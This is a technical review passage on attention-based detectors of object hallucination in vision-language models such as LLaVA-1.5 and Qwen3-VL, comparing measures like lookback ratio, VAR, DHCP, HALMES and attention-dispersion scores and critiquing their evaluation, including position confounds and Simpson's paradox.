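The same attention weights can appear to favour the image when they are summed and the caption when they are averaged per token. Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its attention to LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, 0.10 to 40 generated tokens and the remaining 0.60 to the prompt. The image's share of the summed attention to image and caption is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. The average is 0.30 / 576 ≈ 0.0005 for an image token and 0.10 / 40 = 0.0025 for a generated token, so the lookback ratio is 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.17.

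The head gives the image three times as much total attention as the caption, but it gives each caption token about five times as much as each image token. With MiniGPT-4's 32 image tokens, the same split between image and caption would give a lookback ratio of 0.79, so values from different models aren't comparable.

With *n* image tokens, the relation between the two measures is

$$\frac{\text{LR}}{1 - \text{LR}} = \frac{A_{\text{image}}}{A_{\text{generated}}} \cdot \frac{g}{n}$$

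In LLaVA-1.5, *n* is always 576. Dividing by it makes the ratio smaller for every mention but doesn't change how one head ranks the mentions. In Qwen3-VL, *n* varies between images, so dividing by it can change the ranking. The number of generated tokens, *g*, differs from mention to mention in every model.

Averaging per token removes the effect of caption length for some heads but introduces one for others. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, its lookback ratio is 0.5 throughout the caption, while the image's share of the summed attention to image and caption falls from 98% after 10 generated tokens to 85% after 100. If a head always gives 0.30 of its attention to the image and 0.10 to the caption, the image's share of the sum stays at 75%, but the head's lookback ratio rises from 0.05 after 10 tokens to 0.34 after 100.

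The lookback ratio also differs from VAR in that it excludes attention to the prompt. If the prompt's share of attention rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and the other two shares halve, VAR falls from 0.30 to 0.15, but the lookback ratio stays the same.

*MetaToken* was an early classifier of this kind for images. For each of 32 heads, it takes the average attention per image token. This equals VAR divided by a constant if the model has a fixed number of image tokens. It adds ten other features: the word's relative position in the caption, how often the caption mentions the object, and eight measures based on the model's output probabilities. The classifier is either a logistic regression or a set of decision trees. Its best AUROC is 92.1% with all the features together, so the result doesn't show how much attention contributes. The detector can't run until the caption is finished, because relative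 position is the word's position divided by the caption's final length.

### A separate input for each head's VAR

Jiang and colleagues trained a two-layer neural network on the individual VAR values of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the same 6,239 mentions on which they had tested SVAR. For layers 5 to 18, the network receives 448 numbers per mention, while SVAR is a single number. They trained a separate network for each of several ranges of layers, using 80% of the mentions for training and 20% for testing. In a different experiment, they increased LLaVA's attention to the image in the same ranges and counted how many of 500 captions still contained a hallucination, compared with 53.0% without the increase.

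| Layers | VAR values per mention | AUROC of the network | Captions with a hallucination after increasing attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 160 | 89.6% | 31.0% |
| 5–18 | 448 | 90.2% | 25.0% |
| 19–26 | 256 | 87.3% | 53.4% |
| 27–31 | 160 | 84.3% | 53.4% |
| 0–31 | 1,024 | 90.3% | – |

Using the same layers, the network reaches 90.2% and SVAR about 74%. SVAR averages across heads, which discards useful information when heads differ in opposite directions. Suppose one head gives the image 0.40 of its attention for real objects and 0.20 for hallucinated ones, while another gives 0.10 and 0.30. The average is 0.25 in both cases, so SVAR can't distinguish them, but a classifier that subtracts one head from the other can. Averaging also weights uninformative heads as heavily as informative ones. The positive and negative heads in Lookback Lens suggest that opposite patterns occur in real models,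 at least for text.

But part of the 16-point gain may have little to do with vision. SVAR has no trained weights, while the network can use anything in the 448 values that correlates with the labels. The image's share of attention tends to fall as a caption grows, by different amounts in different heads. The network could use that pattern to estimate how far into the caption a word appears.

Layers 5 to 18 give the highest score of the four separate ranges, and Jiang and colleagues take this as support for their view that these layers gather visual information. But they score only 0.6 points higher than layers 0 to 4, which supply about a third as many inputs. With around 1,250 test mentions, the sampling error of an AUROC near 90% is about one point, so the experiment is too small to rank the early layers, the middle layers and the full network.

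The early layers may do so well because their attention ratios reflect how far into the caption the word appears or, if the weights come from the object word's own position, the object's name. Both explanations also apply to PAS at layer 0. The early layers may also respond to the objects in the picture, since the image tokens have passed through CLIP before they reach layer 0. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

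Increasing attention to the image in the early layers reduced hallucinated captions from 53.0% to 31.0%, so these layers do affect what the model writes. However, layers that are useful for detection aren't necessarily good places to intervene. The VAR values of layers 19 to 26 detect hallucinations with an AUROC of 87.3%, but increasing attention to the image in those layers didn't reduce hallucinations at all.

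The scores also depend on how the data were divided. Jiang and colleagues report an 80/20 split but not whether all mentions from one image went to the same side. The 2,000 images have about three mentions each. If the split was by mention, then for a test mention in a caption with three, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one of the other two was in the training set. Mentions from the same caption share an image and may name the same missing object, so the network could score well partly because it had trained on that caption.

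*MetaToken* reports averages over ten random splits by caption, which avoids this problem as long as each image has one caption. Its scores are similarly high, which is some evidence that a classifier can reach about 90% on new images, although *MetaToken* uses extra features. *HaloProbe* (2026), which also uses the word's position and repetition, reports an AUROC more than three points above that of Jiang and colleagues' detector on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

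### Attention to every image token: DHCP

VAR adds up a head's attention over the whole image. *DHCP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weight on each image token separate, so its classifier can use where the attention goes as well as how much there is. For each layer and head, it averages the weights over all the tokens of the model's answer. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this gives 576 × 32 × 32 = 589,824 numbers per answer. The classifier is a two-layer network with 128 hidden units, so its first layer has about 75 million weights, which is large for a detector but small compared with the 7 billion parameters of the model it checks.

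Zhang and colleagues trained it mainly on yes/no questions. Following the recipe of POPE, they generated about 408,000 questions on 22,670 COCO images and kept the training and test images apart. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the detector caught 85.9% of the wrong answers, and 82.5% of its alarms were correct. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number (their harmonic mean), for hallucinated answers:

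| Model | Questions on COCO | Questions on GQA | Whole captions | Captions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.2% | 51.0% | 45.1% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.1% | 44.2% | 75.8% | 52% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 76.2% | 46.7% | 45.7% | 28% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6% | 47.6% | 75.8% | 47% |

The detectors' scores fall by 23 to 40 points on GQA, another image collection, which they were not trained on. Zhang and colleagues call the performance robust, but for LLaVA only 36% of the alarms on GQA were correct. Label errors may explain part of the drop, because the GQA labels came from an automatic image-segmentation model.

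Many of the errors in the yes/no test are the opposite of object hallucination, because the model answers no about an object that is present. On the official POPE questions, LLaVA answered no for 21% of the present objects and yes for only 2% to 9% of the absent ones. When Zhang and colleagues reversed every answer that DHCP flagged, the share of present objects with a yes answer rose from 79% to 96%, so many of the flagged answers must have been incorrect no answers. The scores therefore measure how well DHCP finds wrong answers in general, rather than how well it finds words for objects that aren't there.

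DHCP may partly be detecting the model's uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" on correct answers to one group of questions. The gap averaged 0.79 for answers that DHCP accepted and 0.49 for those it flagged. The researchers argue that the flagged answers were often lucky guesses and that these false alarms are therefore useful. But the model's output probabilities are available without attention data, so it matters how well they detect hallucinations on their own.

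DHCP does best on questions about whether an object is present. On AMBER, a test that also asks about attributes and relations, its F1 score for InstructBLIP was 95% for objects, 50% for attributes and 56% for relations. It flagged nearly all the answers about relations, accepting only 23% of the correct ones.

Each captioning example is a whole caption, which counts as hallucinated if CHAIR finds at least one hallucinated object in it. The F1 scores differ between models partly because some models produce hallucinated captions more often. A detector that flagged captions at random, at the rate hallucinated captions occur, would get an F1 score equal to that rate. DHCP scores 24 points above this baseline for LLaVA and 21 points above it for Qwen2.5-VL, a much smaller difference than between their raw scores in the table.

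Averaging over the caption also weakens the signal. Zhang and colleagues point out that two hallucinated tokens in a 50-token caption contribute only 4% of the average. In one example caption, they apply the same classifier to single tokens and it flags a hallucinated phrase, but they leave training on single tokens to future work. Because DHCP judges the caption as a whole, its caption scores are not comparable with those of detectors that judge each object mention.

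### Warning signs before the object word: HALMES

*HALMES*, from November 2026, tests whether attention gives a warning before the model names the object. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it records 1,156 numbers at each position leading up to the object word. Of these, 1,152 are the VAR values of 36 layers with 32 heads each. The other four are averages over all heads and layers: attention per prompt token, attention per generated token, a ratio of text to image attention, and the entropy of the attention weights. In simplified notation, the last two are

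$$R = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{image}}}, \qquad E = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \log a_i}{\log N}$$

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. *E* is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 1 if every token gets the same amount.

The ratio *R* divides the average attention per generated token by the total attention to the image. For the head in the earlier example, it is 0.0025 / 0.30, or about 0.008. If the caption grew from 40 to 80 tokens and the shares of attention to the generated text and the image stayed the same, *R* would halve. In the HALMES data, attention per generated token and *R* are both lower before hallucinated objects, which the paper interprets as weaker reliance on the earlier text. Longer captions would produce the same pattern, as with the *AdaIAT* result, so this finding doesn't conflict with PAS.

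For each object word, HALMES takes the positions from the start of the caption up to the token before the word, or optionally only the most recent of them. It summarises each of the 1,156 features by its mean, its mean over the last five tokens, its standard deviation, its slope and its maximum, and feeds the resulting 5,780 numbers to a small neural network. Using captions of 5,000 COCO images, HALMES reached an AUROC of 91.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 90.5% on InternVL3.5-8B. It reached 88.2% on Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces part of its standard attention with a variant that needs less computation.

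These results suggest that much of the signal exists before the model writes the object word. They also rule out the explanation that the classifier scores well by recognising the word from attention computed at the word's own position. But the data selection probably makes the task easier. HALMES discards every correct mention that comes after the first hallucination in a caption, because the model may already have gone off track. The remaining correct examples therefore all come before the first hallucination, while hallucinated examples can come from anywhere from that point on, so a late position in the caption is a stronger sign of hallucination than in ordinary use.

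As with Jiang and colleagues' network, examples from the same image may appear in both the training and validation sets. HALMES balances the labels between the two sets but doesn't mention keeping each image's examples together. The problem could be worse here, because the text before a caption's third object includes the text before its second. If those two examples were in different sets, the network would be tested on text it had mostly seen in training.

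The reported error rates also need adjusting for real captions. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the classifier catches 86.4% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 12.9% of correct mentions. These rates and the reported accuracy of 86.7% imply that about half of the test examples were hallucinated. If only 20% were hallucinated, which is closer to the rates in Chen and colleagues' study, about 63% of the mentions it flagged would be hallucinations.

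The VAR values of individual heads matter most to HALMES. Without them, AUROC falls to 78.9% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 81.7% on InternVL3.5-8B. Leaving out any one of the other features lowers AUROC by 2 to 4 points. This is true even of *R*, which can be calculated at each position from the remaining features, so losses of this size may reflect how well the network happened to train more than the information in a feature. As in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, no range of layers stands out. When the four other features are included, VAR from the first, middle or last third of the layers gives an AUROC between 88% and 91% on both models.

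In the HALMES data, attention to the image (VAR) is higher before correct objects in the early layers and higher before hallucinated objects in the middle and deep layers. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite in LLaVA's middle layers, where real objects received more attention to the image. The two studies use different models, and HALMES includes attention over many earlier tokens, so their results don't contradict each other. A trained classifier can adapt to either pattern, but a fixed rule such as "low SVAR means hallucination" could fail on the HALMES data.

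HALMES uses its score to decide when to apply contrastive decoding, which adjusts the model's output probabilities by comparing them with those from a distorted input. The score triggered this correction at about 70% of steps, so in practice only the steps with the safest scores were left uncorrected. Choosing steps this way still reduced hallucinations. On 100 COCO images, averaged over five versions of contrastive decoding, 12.3% of object mentions were hallucinated with HALMES, compared with 13.1% when the correction was always on and 14.6% when it was on at a random 70% of steps.

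The classifier loses accuracy when it is applied to a model it wasn't trained on, even though both main models have 36 layers of 32 heads. It reached an AUROC of 80.0% when trained on InternVL3.5-8B and tested on Qwen3-VL-8B, and 85.7% in the other direction. In both cases it wrongly flagged about a third of the correct mentions. A new vision-language model would therefore need its own labelled captions, unless a design like LEMON's, which doesn't depend on the numbering of heads, also works for images.

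## Using where attention lands instead of how much there is

SVAR and PAS add up attention, so they can't distinguish a head that concentrates on one part of the picture from a head that spreads the same amount over all of it. Some researchers think summing discards the most useful information. Their detectors measure which patches receive the attention, or how widely it spreads.

### Equal amounts in the later layers

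*Same Attention, Different Truths* makes the most direct argument against using the amount of attention to the image. It had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 random COCO images and measured how much each word attended to the image in every layer. Words that didn't name objects attended little to the image after the first two layers. Attention from object words was highest in layers 20 to 27, where it was about the same for mentions that CHAIR labeled real and those it labeled hallucinated.

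The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports the same pattern for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Each model had its own range of later layers with high attention to the image, and none showed a statistically significant difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects in that range. The researchers conclude that too little attention to the image doesn't explain object hallucination.

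This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found more attention to the image for real objects, but the two studies compare different layers. *Same Attention, Different Truths* counts layers from 1, so its layers 20 to 27 are layers 19 to 26 in Jiang and colleagues' numbering. These start just after the range that SVAR covers. Within SVAR's range, the gap between real and hallucinated objects is about three percentage points, which is easy to miss on a plot that runs from 0 to 100% but can still help a detector.

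Individual heads can also behave differently for real and hallucinated objects even when the averages in the later layers are equal. Jiang and colleagues' network reached an AUROC of 87.3% using the separate VAR values from these same eight layers, though some of that may come from the word's position in the caption. The finding of equal attention applies only to the average over heads, so it doesn't rule out the amount of attention as a signal.

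### Reading the attended patches

*Same Attention, Different Truths* proposes checking what the attended patches contain. Its detector works in four steps:

1. Find the object words by keeping nouns that give the image more than 15% of their attention, on average, in layers 20 to 27.
2. For each object word, select the three image tokens that receive the most attention in those layers.
3. Read each of the three as a word with the logit lens.
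4. Accept the mention if one of these words matches the object's name or a close synonym. Otherwise, flag it as hallucinated.

When LLaVA correctly mentioned a suitcase, for example, the logit lens decoded the attended patches as "suit" and "lug," fragments of "suitcase" and "luggage." When it hallucinated a handbag, it attended to folds of clothing and small shadows, which the logit lens decoded as "bottle."

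On LLaVA-1.5-7B, *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports 79% precision, 80% recall and an F1 score of 79%, compared with an F1 of 68% for both SVAR and Internal Confidence. Internal Confidence also uses the logit lens, but it searches all the image tokens for the object's name. Restricting the search to the most attended patches seems to help, so the location of attention adds information beyond what the logit lens provides.

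The number of patches affects both recall and precision. With one patch, the detector catches 85% of hallucinations, but only 59% of the objects it flags are hallucinated. With five, there are more chances of a match, so recall falls to 67% and precision rises to 81%. The researchers seem to have chosen three using the same images as the final test, since the scores are identical. With two or four patches, F1 is about 75%, still well above SVAR's.

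The method depends on whether the logit lens can decode a model's image tokens into meaningful words. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it does so only in the last one or two layers, and F1 falls to 70%.

### Hiding the attended patches

To find out why the model attends to these patches, the researchers covered them and had the model caption the image again. About two-thirds of LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinated objects disappeared from the new captions. The paper calls these visual uncertainty hallucinations and attributes them to blurry or ambiguous parts of the image, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model called a bowl.

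The other third of the hallucinated objects remained in the new caption, and the model's attention moved to different patches. The paper calls these contextual prior hallucinations because they seem to come from what usually appears in such a scene. In one kitchen, Shikra-7B mentioned a microwave that wasn't there while attending to a patch that the logit lens decoded as "vent." On this account, the model has learned to attend to some part of the image before naming any object, even when the image has little influence on which object it names.

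The experiment supports the idea that a model can attend to image patches while producing a word that doesn't depend on them. The two-to-one split is less certain, because a new caption can leave out a word for other reasons. In one example, the new caption left out both the hallucinated bicycle and a parked car from the first caption. Hiding the same number of random patches would show how often words drop out by chance.

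When the researchers masked the patches behind every flagged word, the share of hallucinated mentions fell by about a third, from 20.4% to 13.9%. If the detector catches 80% of hallucinations and masking removes two-thirds of those, the share should fall by about half. The actual drop may have been smaller partly because the rewritten captions contained new hallucinations.

In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared real and hallucinated objects using 200 COCO images that reliably led LLaVA-1.5-7B to hallucinate. For each object, they replaced the eight image tokens that received the most attention with zeros and generated a new caption. About 80% of hallucinated objects disappeared, compared with 10% of real ones. If words disappeared only because the model was writing a new caption, the two rates should be closer. But eight tokens cover little more than 1% of the picture, so most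 of a real object usually stays visible. The real objects that disappeared were mostly small or near the edge.

Che and colleagues also found a case where the attended patches did match the hallucinated words. LLaVA reported apples and oranges at a fruit stand that had neither, and the logit lens decoded three of the attended tokens as "apple" and "orange." The check in *Same Attention, Different Truths* would accept such a mention as real. It can detect a mismatch between the word and the model's interpretation of the patch, but there may be no mismatch if the model has misidentified the patch.

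### Measuring how widely attention spreads

Other detectors measure the shape of the attention map, regardless of what the patches contain. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) gives a typical example. The model's attention was concentrated on the computer when it correctly wrote "computer," but spread across the image when it hallucinated a potted plant.

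The usual measure of spread is normalised entropy, which HALMES applies to all tokens. Here it covers only the image's patches, so it is 0 if one patch receives all of the attention on the image and 1 if every patch receives the same amount.

A large object can raise entropy even when the model attends only to that object. If a head spreads its attention evenly over an elephant that covers 144 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches, the normalized entropy is log 144 / log 576, or 0.78. A head that divides its attention evenly among ten unrelated patches has an entropy of 0.36. In *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using a separate model to divide the image into classes such as sofa, dog and floor. They add up the attention within each class and calculate the entropy over classes, so attention that stays on the elephant has an entropy of 0.

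Song and colleagues calculate this for each head and multiply one minus the entropy by the head's VAR. The score is high only if the head gives the image a lot of attention and concentrates it on few classes. They average the score over all heads in the middle layers, and the method needs no training. On captions of 1,000 COCO images, its AUROC was 76.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 75.7% for the 13-billion-parameter version, compared with 74.9% and 74.7% for the amount of attention alone. These gains are small given that the method has to run a second model on every image.

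Averaging the heads' attention maps and then computing entropy gives a different result from averaging the heads' entropies. If 32 heads each attend to a single, different patch, every head has an entropy of 0, but the averaged map has an entropy of 0.55. A scattered average map can therefore mean either that each head is unfocused or that the heads focus on different patches. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* identifies this kind of disagreement between heads as one of two main factors behind hallucination, so averaging the maps first may help a detector by capturing it.

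### A patch-level dispersion score

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, start from averaged maps. They calculate their Attention Dispersion Score separately for each layer:

1. Average the attention to each patch over all heads.
2. Select the 10% of patches with the most attention, about 58 in LLaVA-1.5.
3. Join selected patches that touch, including at corners, and discard very small groups. This is meant to remove attention sinks, which receive much attention but pass on little information.
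4. Add up the attention in the remaining groups to get *m*.
5. Calculate the normalised entropy *H* of the attention among the other 90% of patches.
6. Combine the two as (1 − *m*) × *H*.

The score is low if most of the attention falls on a few connected regions, and high if it is scattered. It may also depend on how much attention the image gets, because the formula doesn't rescale the weights in *m* to sum to 1 over the image. If the image gets only 12% of the attention, *m* can't exceed 0.12.

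The detector's second measure uses similarity instead of attention. In each layer, it compares the vector for the object word with the vector for every patch and averages the similarity of the best-matching 5%. For a 32-layer model, the two measures give 64 numbers per mention, and a small classifier learns how to combine them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on captions of 4,000 COCO images, with 10% of the images held out and GPT-4o labelling the mentions. The best version had an AUROC of 88% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 94% on both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. SVAR scored 75%, 68% and 87%. But SVAR did much better in another of their experiments, in which they trained a small network on SVAR's features and then added their own. These are the AUROC figures in percent:

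| Classifier input | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR's features | 85.1 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| SVAR's features and dispersion | 89.0 | 89.1 | 88.0 |
| SVAR's features, dispersion and similarity | 89.4 | 90.3 | 89.5 |

The dispersion score adds 1 to 4 points beyond what the amount of attention provides. This is a fairer estimate of its value than the gap of up to 26 points in the main comparison, because that comparison also includes the similarity measure.

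Most of the dispersion score's performance comes from combining layers. On LLaVA, a classifier using the scores from layers 6 to 12 reached 72%, and later ranges did worse, but using all layers together reached 86%. The classifier may be learning how dispersion changes through the network. Layers 1 to 5, which Nguyen and colleagues didn't test separately, may also contribute a lot, as layer 0 does in PAS.

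### Attention drift with mask verification

A detector from September 2026 measures how the attention map changes between layers. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, call it CADMP. To score an object word, the method follows these steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention to the image over all heads at the position that predicts the word, and rescale it to sum to 1.
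2. Measure the drift from each layer to the next with the KL divergence, which gives 31 numbers for a 32-layer model.
3. Find the largest drift and take the attention map from the layer just before it.
4. Cover the 30% of the picture with the most attention in that map with grey.
5. Run the model again with the same preceding text and record the new probability of the same word.
6. Give a small trained network the drift values, the word's probability before and after masking, and the difference between the two.

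With *p<sub>ℓ</sub>(i)* as patch *i*'s share of the attention in layer *ℓ*, the drift is

$$K_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_\ell(i) \log \frac{p_\ell(i)}{p_{\ell-1}(i)}$$

The rescaling in step 1 removes the total amount of attention, so the drift depends only on where the attention goes. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the drift was larger for hallucinated objects, especially around layers 8 to 16. The masking step tests more directly whether the attended region causes the model to produce the word. If it does, hiding the region should lower the word's probability.

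Wen and colleagues used captions of 5,000 COCO images and kept each image's mentions together when they divided the data. They also tested yes/no questions from POPE. The table gives AUROC in percent:

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Captions** | | | |
| Drift and masking | 87.4 | 82.6 | 87.1 |
| Drift only | 85.7 | 80.3 | 86.3 |
| Masking only | 72.8 | 66.1 | 57.8 |
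| Word's original probability | 71.5 | 63.6 | 61.8 |
| SVAR | 80.9 | 74.2 | 82.5 |
| **Yes/no questions** | | | |
| Drift and masking | 81.4 | 82.5 | 81.1 |
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 81.1 | 80.8 | 83.2 |
| SVAR | 70.2 | 70.1 | 62.5 |

On captions, nearly all of the performance comes from drift. The masking features include the word's original probability, but they do little better than that probability alone, and slightly worse on InternVL2.5-4B. On yes/no questions, the full method performs about as well as the entropy of the model's output, which doesn't need attention data, training or a second run.

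The drift values are also useful mainly as a full sequence. In one experiment on LLaVA, the largest drift alone had an AUROC of 73%, the average drift 78%, and the full sequence 88%. A large jump in attention is therefore a fairly weak sign of hallucination without a classifier that has learned the usual pattern across layers.

Wen and colleagues expect real objects to be more sensitive to masking, whereas Che and colleagues found that hallucinated objects disappear more easily. The difference may come from how much of the image and text each experiment changes. Wen and colleagues cover 30% of the picture, which can hide a real object completely, while Che and colleagues remove eight image tokens, which usually leaves most of it visible. Wen and colleagues also keep the preceding text fixed, so a fork mentioned after "a plate and a knife" still has those words to support it. Che and colleagues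 generate the whole caption again, so the knife may disappear too.

### Attention maps and correct answers

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether focused attention is a sign of a correct answer, and found almost no relationship between the two. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged the attention to the image over all heads and answer tokens, then measured the resulting map's entropy and its fragmentation, which they define as the number of separate high-attention regions minus one.

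Across 3,090 examples, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for fragmentation. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.05 to 0.04, so even a modest relationship is unlikely in this data. On adversarial POPE questions alone, the two measures had an AUROC between 50% and 51% on every model.

Mann and colleagues found more by training a neural network on LLaVA's averaged attention maps from all 32 layers, or 18,432 numbers per answer. The network reached an AUROC of 72.5%, while a classifier that used the hidden state of a single layer reached 95.6%. They conclude that attention contains some information about correctness, but much less than the hidden states do.

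Attention probably works better than that comparison suggests. The hidden-state classifiers trained on 60% of the 1,000 adversarial POPE questions. If the attention network used the same split, it had only about 600 examples for learning millions of weights. DHCP trained on far more questions and kept the attention heads separate. It caught most of LLaVA's wrong answers, and most of its alarms were correct.

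Another result suggests caution about Mann and colleagues' test. LLaVA's output probabilities were also nearly useless in it, with an AUROC of 50% for their entropy and 54% for the model's confidence in its answer. Wen and colleagues obtained 81% with output entropy on the same model, using all three kinds of POPE question. Adversarial questions are harder, but such a large gap suggests that the two groups also differed in how they ran the model or scored its answers.

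The shape of the attention map didn't predict correctness, but when Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points on LLaVA and 11.3 on PaliGemma. They take this as evidence that attention is necessary for extracting visual features. However, the experiment removed patches without changing the attention mechanism, and hiding 30% of an image could reduce accuracy wherever the mask fell. Wen and colleagues did compare mask locations, and found that masking the most attended regions gave better detection than masking random ones.

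A model can focus its attention on the right object and still answer incorrectly. When asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma attended closely to the dog but incorrectly answered no. Attention was concentrated on the right object in about 15% of the LLaVA failures that the researchers examined. In about 22% of correct answers it was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

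### Why captions and questions give different results

A signal that would be useful in captions can look useless on a yes/no test. Suppose a model's attention is always concentrated when the object is present and always scattered when it is absent, whatever the model answers. In a caption, naming an object amounts to saying yes, so scattered attention would identify every hallucination. In POPE, half of the questions are about absent objects, where the correct answer is no. If the model makes equally many mistakes on both halves, scattered attention is just as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, so its correlation with correctness is zero even though attention perfectly indicates whether the object is there.

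The relationship can reverse if most errors are wrong "no" answers about objects that are present, as Zhang and colleagues found for LLaVA. This may be why Nguyen and colleagues report an AUROC of only 37% for SVAR on POPE. Analysing "yes" and "no" answers separately would test this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues' own detector reached 75% on POPE, well below its 88% on LLaVA's captions.

The mix of questions also matters. About two-thirds of Mann and colleagues' pooled examples seem to be about counting or spatial relations, where attending to several regions can be appropriate. In a picture of three baseball players, LLaVA attended to three regions but answered "Four" with 92% confidence. The mix can't fully explain the chance-level results, though, because entropy and fragmentation were also at chance on POPE alone.

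Averaging over a whole answer could also weaken the signal. When a model writes a caption, it pays little attention to the image while generating words that don't name objects, so a detector works better if it uses only the attention from the object word. POPE answers are usually a single word, so there is little to average.

Averaging over heads doesn't explain the disagreement either, because both Nguyen and colleagues and Wen and colleagues average the heads and still detect hallucinations in captions. Mann and colleagues computed correlations, whereas these two groups train a classifier on a sequence of values from many layers. Song and colleagues' untrained score, which also measures spread, is only one or two points better than a score based on the amount of attention. So the shape of a single attention map seems to be a weak signal in captions too, and the high scores seem to depend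 on training.

It is less clear what the classifiers learn from those sequences, because an object word can appear anywhere in a caption, while the answer to a yes/no question nearly always comes first. If attention maps become more scattered as a caption grows, a classifier could use the scatter to estimate the word's position, which would help on captions but not on POPE's yes/no questions. *HaloProbe* treats position as a separate feature from attention, but Nguyen and colleagues' detector and CADMP do not.

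## How position in the caption distorts comparisons of average attention

The image's share of attention tends to fall as a caption grows, and hallucinated objects tend to come later in captions than real ones. Together, these tendencies are enough to make average attention to the image lower for hallucinated objects, even if the model attends to the image equally for both kinds of object at the same position in the caption.

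### Why attention to the image falls

The image has to compete for attention with more and more text. If a head gave every token the same weight, the image's share with *n* image tokens, *m* prompt tokens and *g* generated tokens would be *n* / (*n* + *m* + *g*). For a prompt of 50 tokens, this gives:

| Image tokens | Image's share after 10 generated tokens | After 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 576 (LLaVA-1.5) | 91% | 70% |
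| 32 (MiniGPT-4) | 35% | 11% |

The lookback ratio would stay at 0.5.

*IKOD* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument. For a fixed query, each new text token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, so the image's share of attention must fall, however unevenly the head spreads its attention. In a real caption the query changes with every word, so a later word can still attend to the image more than an earlier one did. The argument explains why added text pushes the image's share down, but how far it falls has to be measured.

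### Measurements on eight models

Yang and colleagues measured attention while eight models from the LLaVA, Qwen-VL, InternVL and InstructBLIP families captioned 500 COCO images. They divided each caption into 20 equal parts and averaged the image's share of attention over all heads and layers. From the first part to the last, the share fell by 26% in InstructBLIP and by 53% (InternVL3) to 80% (LLaVA-OneVision) in the other models. Depending on the model, between 91% and 99.5% of heads gave the image less attention in the last fifth of the caption than in the first, so a few unusual heads can't explain the drop.

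If attention heads weighted all tokens equally, the image's share of attention in LLaVA-1.5 would drop by about an eighth over a caption of 90 tokens, but it dropped by more than half. InstructBLIP has only 32 image tokens, so with equal weights its share would drop the most, but it dropped the least. The image supplies most of LLaVA-1.5's tokens but receives only about 11% of the attention early in the caption, so a few dozen caption tokens with high weights can reduce its share quickly. InstructBLIP's 32 image tokens receive more than half of the attention even late in the caption.

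To counteract the fall, Yang and colleagues compressed the text after the image to 40% of its original number of tokens. They replaced the keys and values of each group of neighbouring text tokens with their averages and left the image tokens unchanged. In the second half of captions, the image's average share of attention rose from 13.8% to 21.5% across the eight models, which supports the view that accumulated text keeps this share low.

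They then combined the predictions from the compressed text with the model's ordinary predictions. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 10.1% to 8.0%, and the captions didn't get shorter. This doesn't show that extra attention to the image caused the drop, because averaging the text tokens also blurs their content. If "plate" and "knife" are blurred, the model may be less likely to add a fork, whatever share of attention the image receives.

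Hallucinated objects came later than real ones in all eight models, by 5 to 22% of the caption's length. The image's share of attention averaged 17.8% when the model was about to write a hallucinated object and 20.0% when it was about to write a real one. Yang and colleagues conclude that dilution weakens the model's grounding in the image. However, they don't compare objects at the same position, so some of the difference in attention could arise because the hallucinated objects came later.

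Dilution may not be why hallucinations come late, either. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) tested the effect of context separately from length. Its prompts included different numbers of sentences about the image, plus filler to keep the total at four, and asked the model for any other details. The amount of context still affected how prone the model was to hallucinate. Late in a caption, a model has usually named the obvious objects already, so it may be running out of things to describe as well as attending less to the image.

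### How an average can point the wrong way

Suppose we split captions into an early and a late half and measure the image's share of attention for each object mention:

| | Real objects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the image, early half | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Attention to the image, late half | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Share of mentions in the early half | 80% | 20% |
| Average attention to the image | 0.36 | 0.26 |

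Hallucinated objects receive more attention than real ones in both halves of the caption, but real objects have the higher overall average. This happens because attention is higher in the first half, which contains 80% of real mentions and only 20% of hallucinated ones. The average is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.36 for real mentions and 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.26 for hallucinated mentions. This kind of reversal, where a trend holds in every group but flips when the groups are combined, is called Simpson's paradox.

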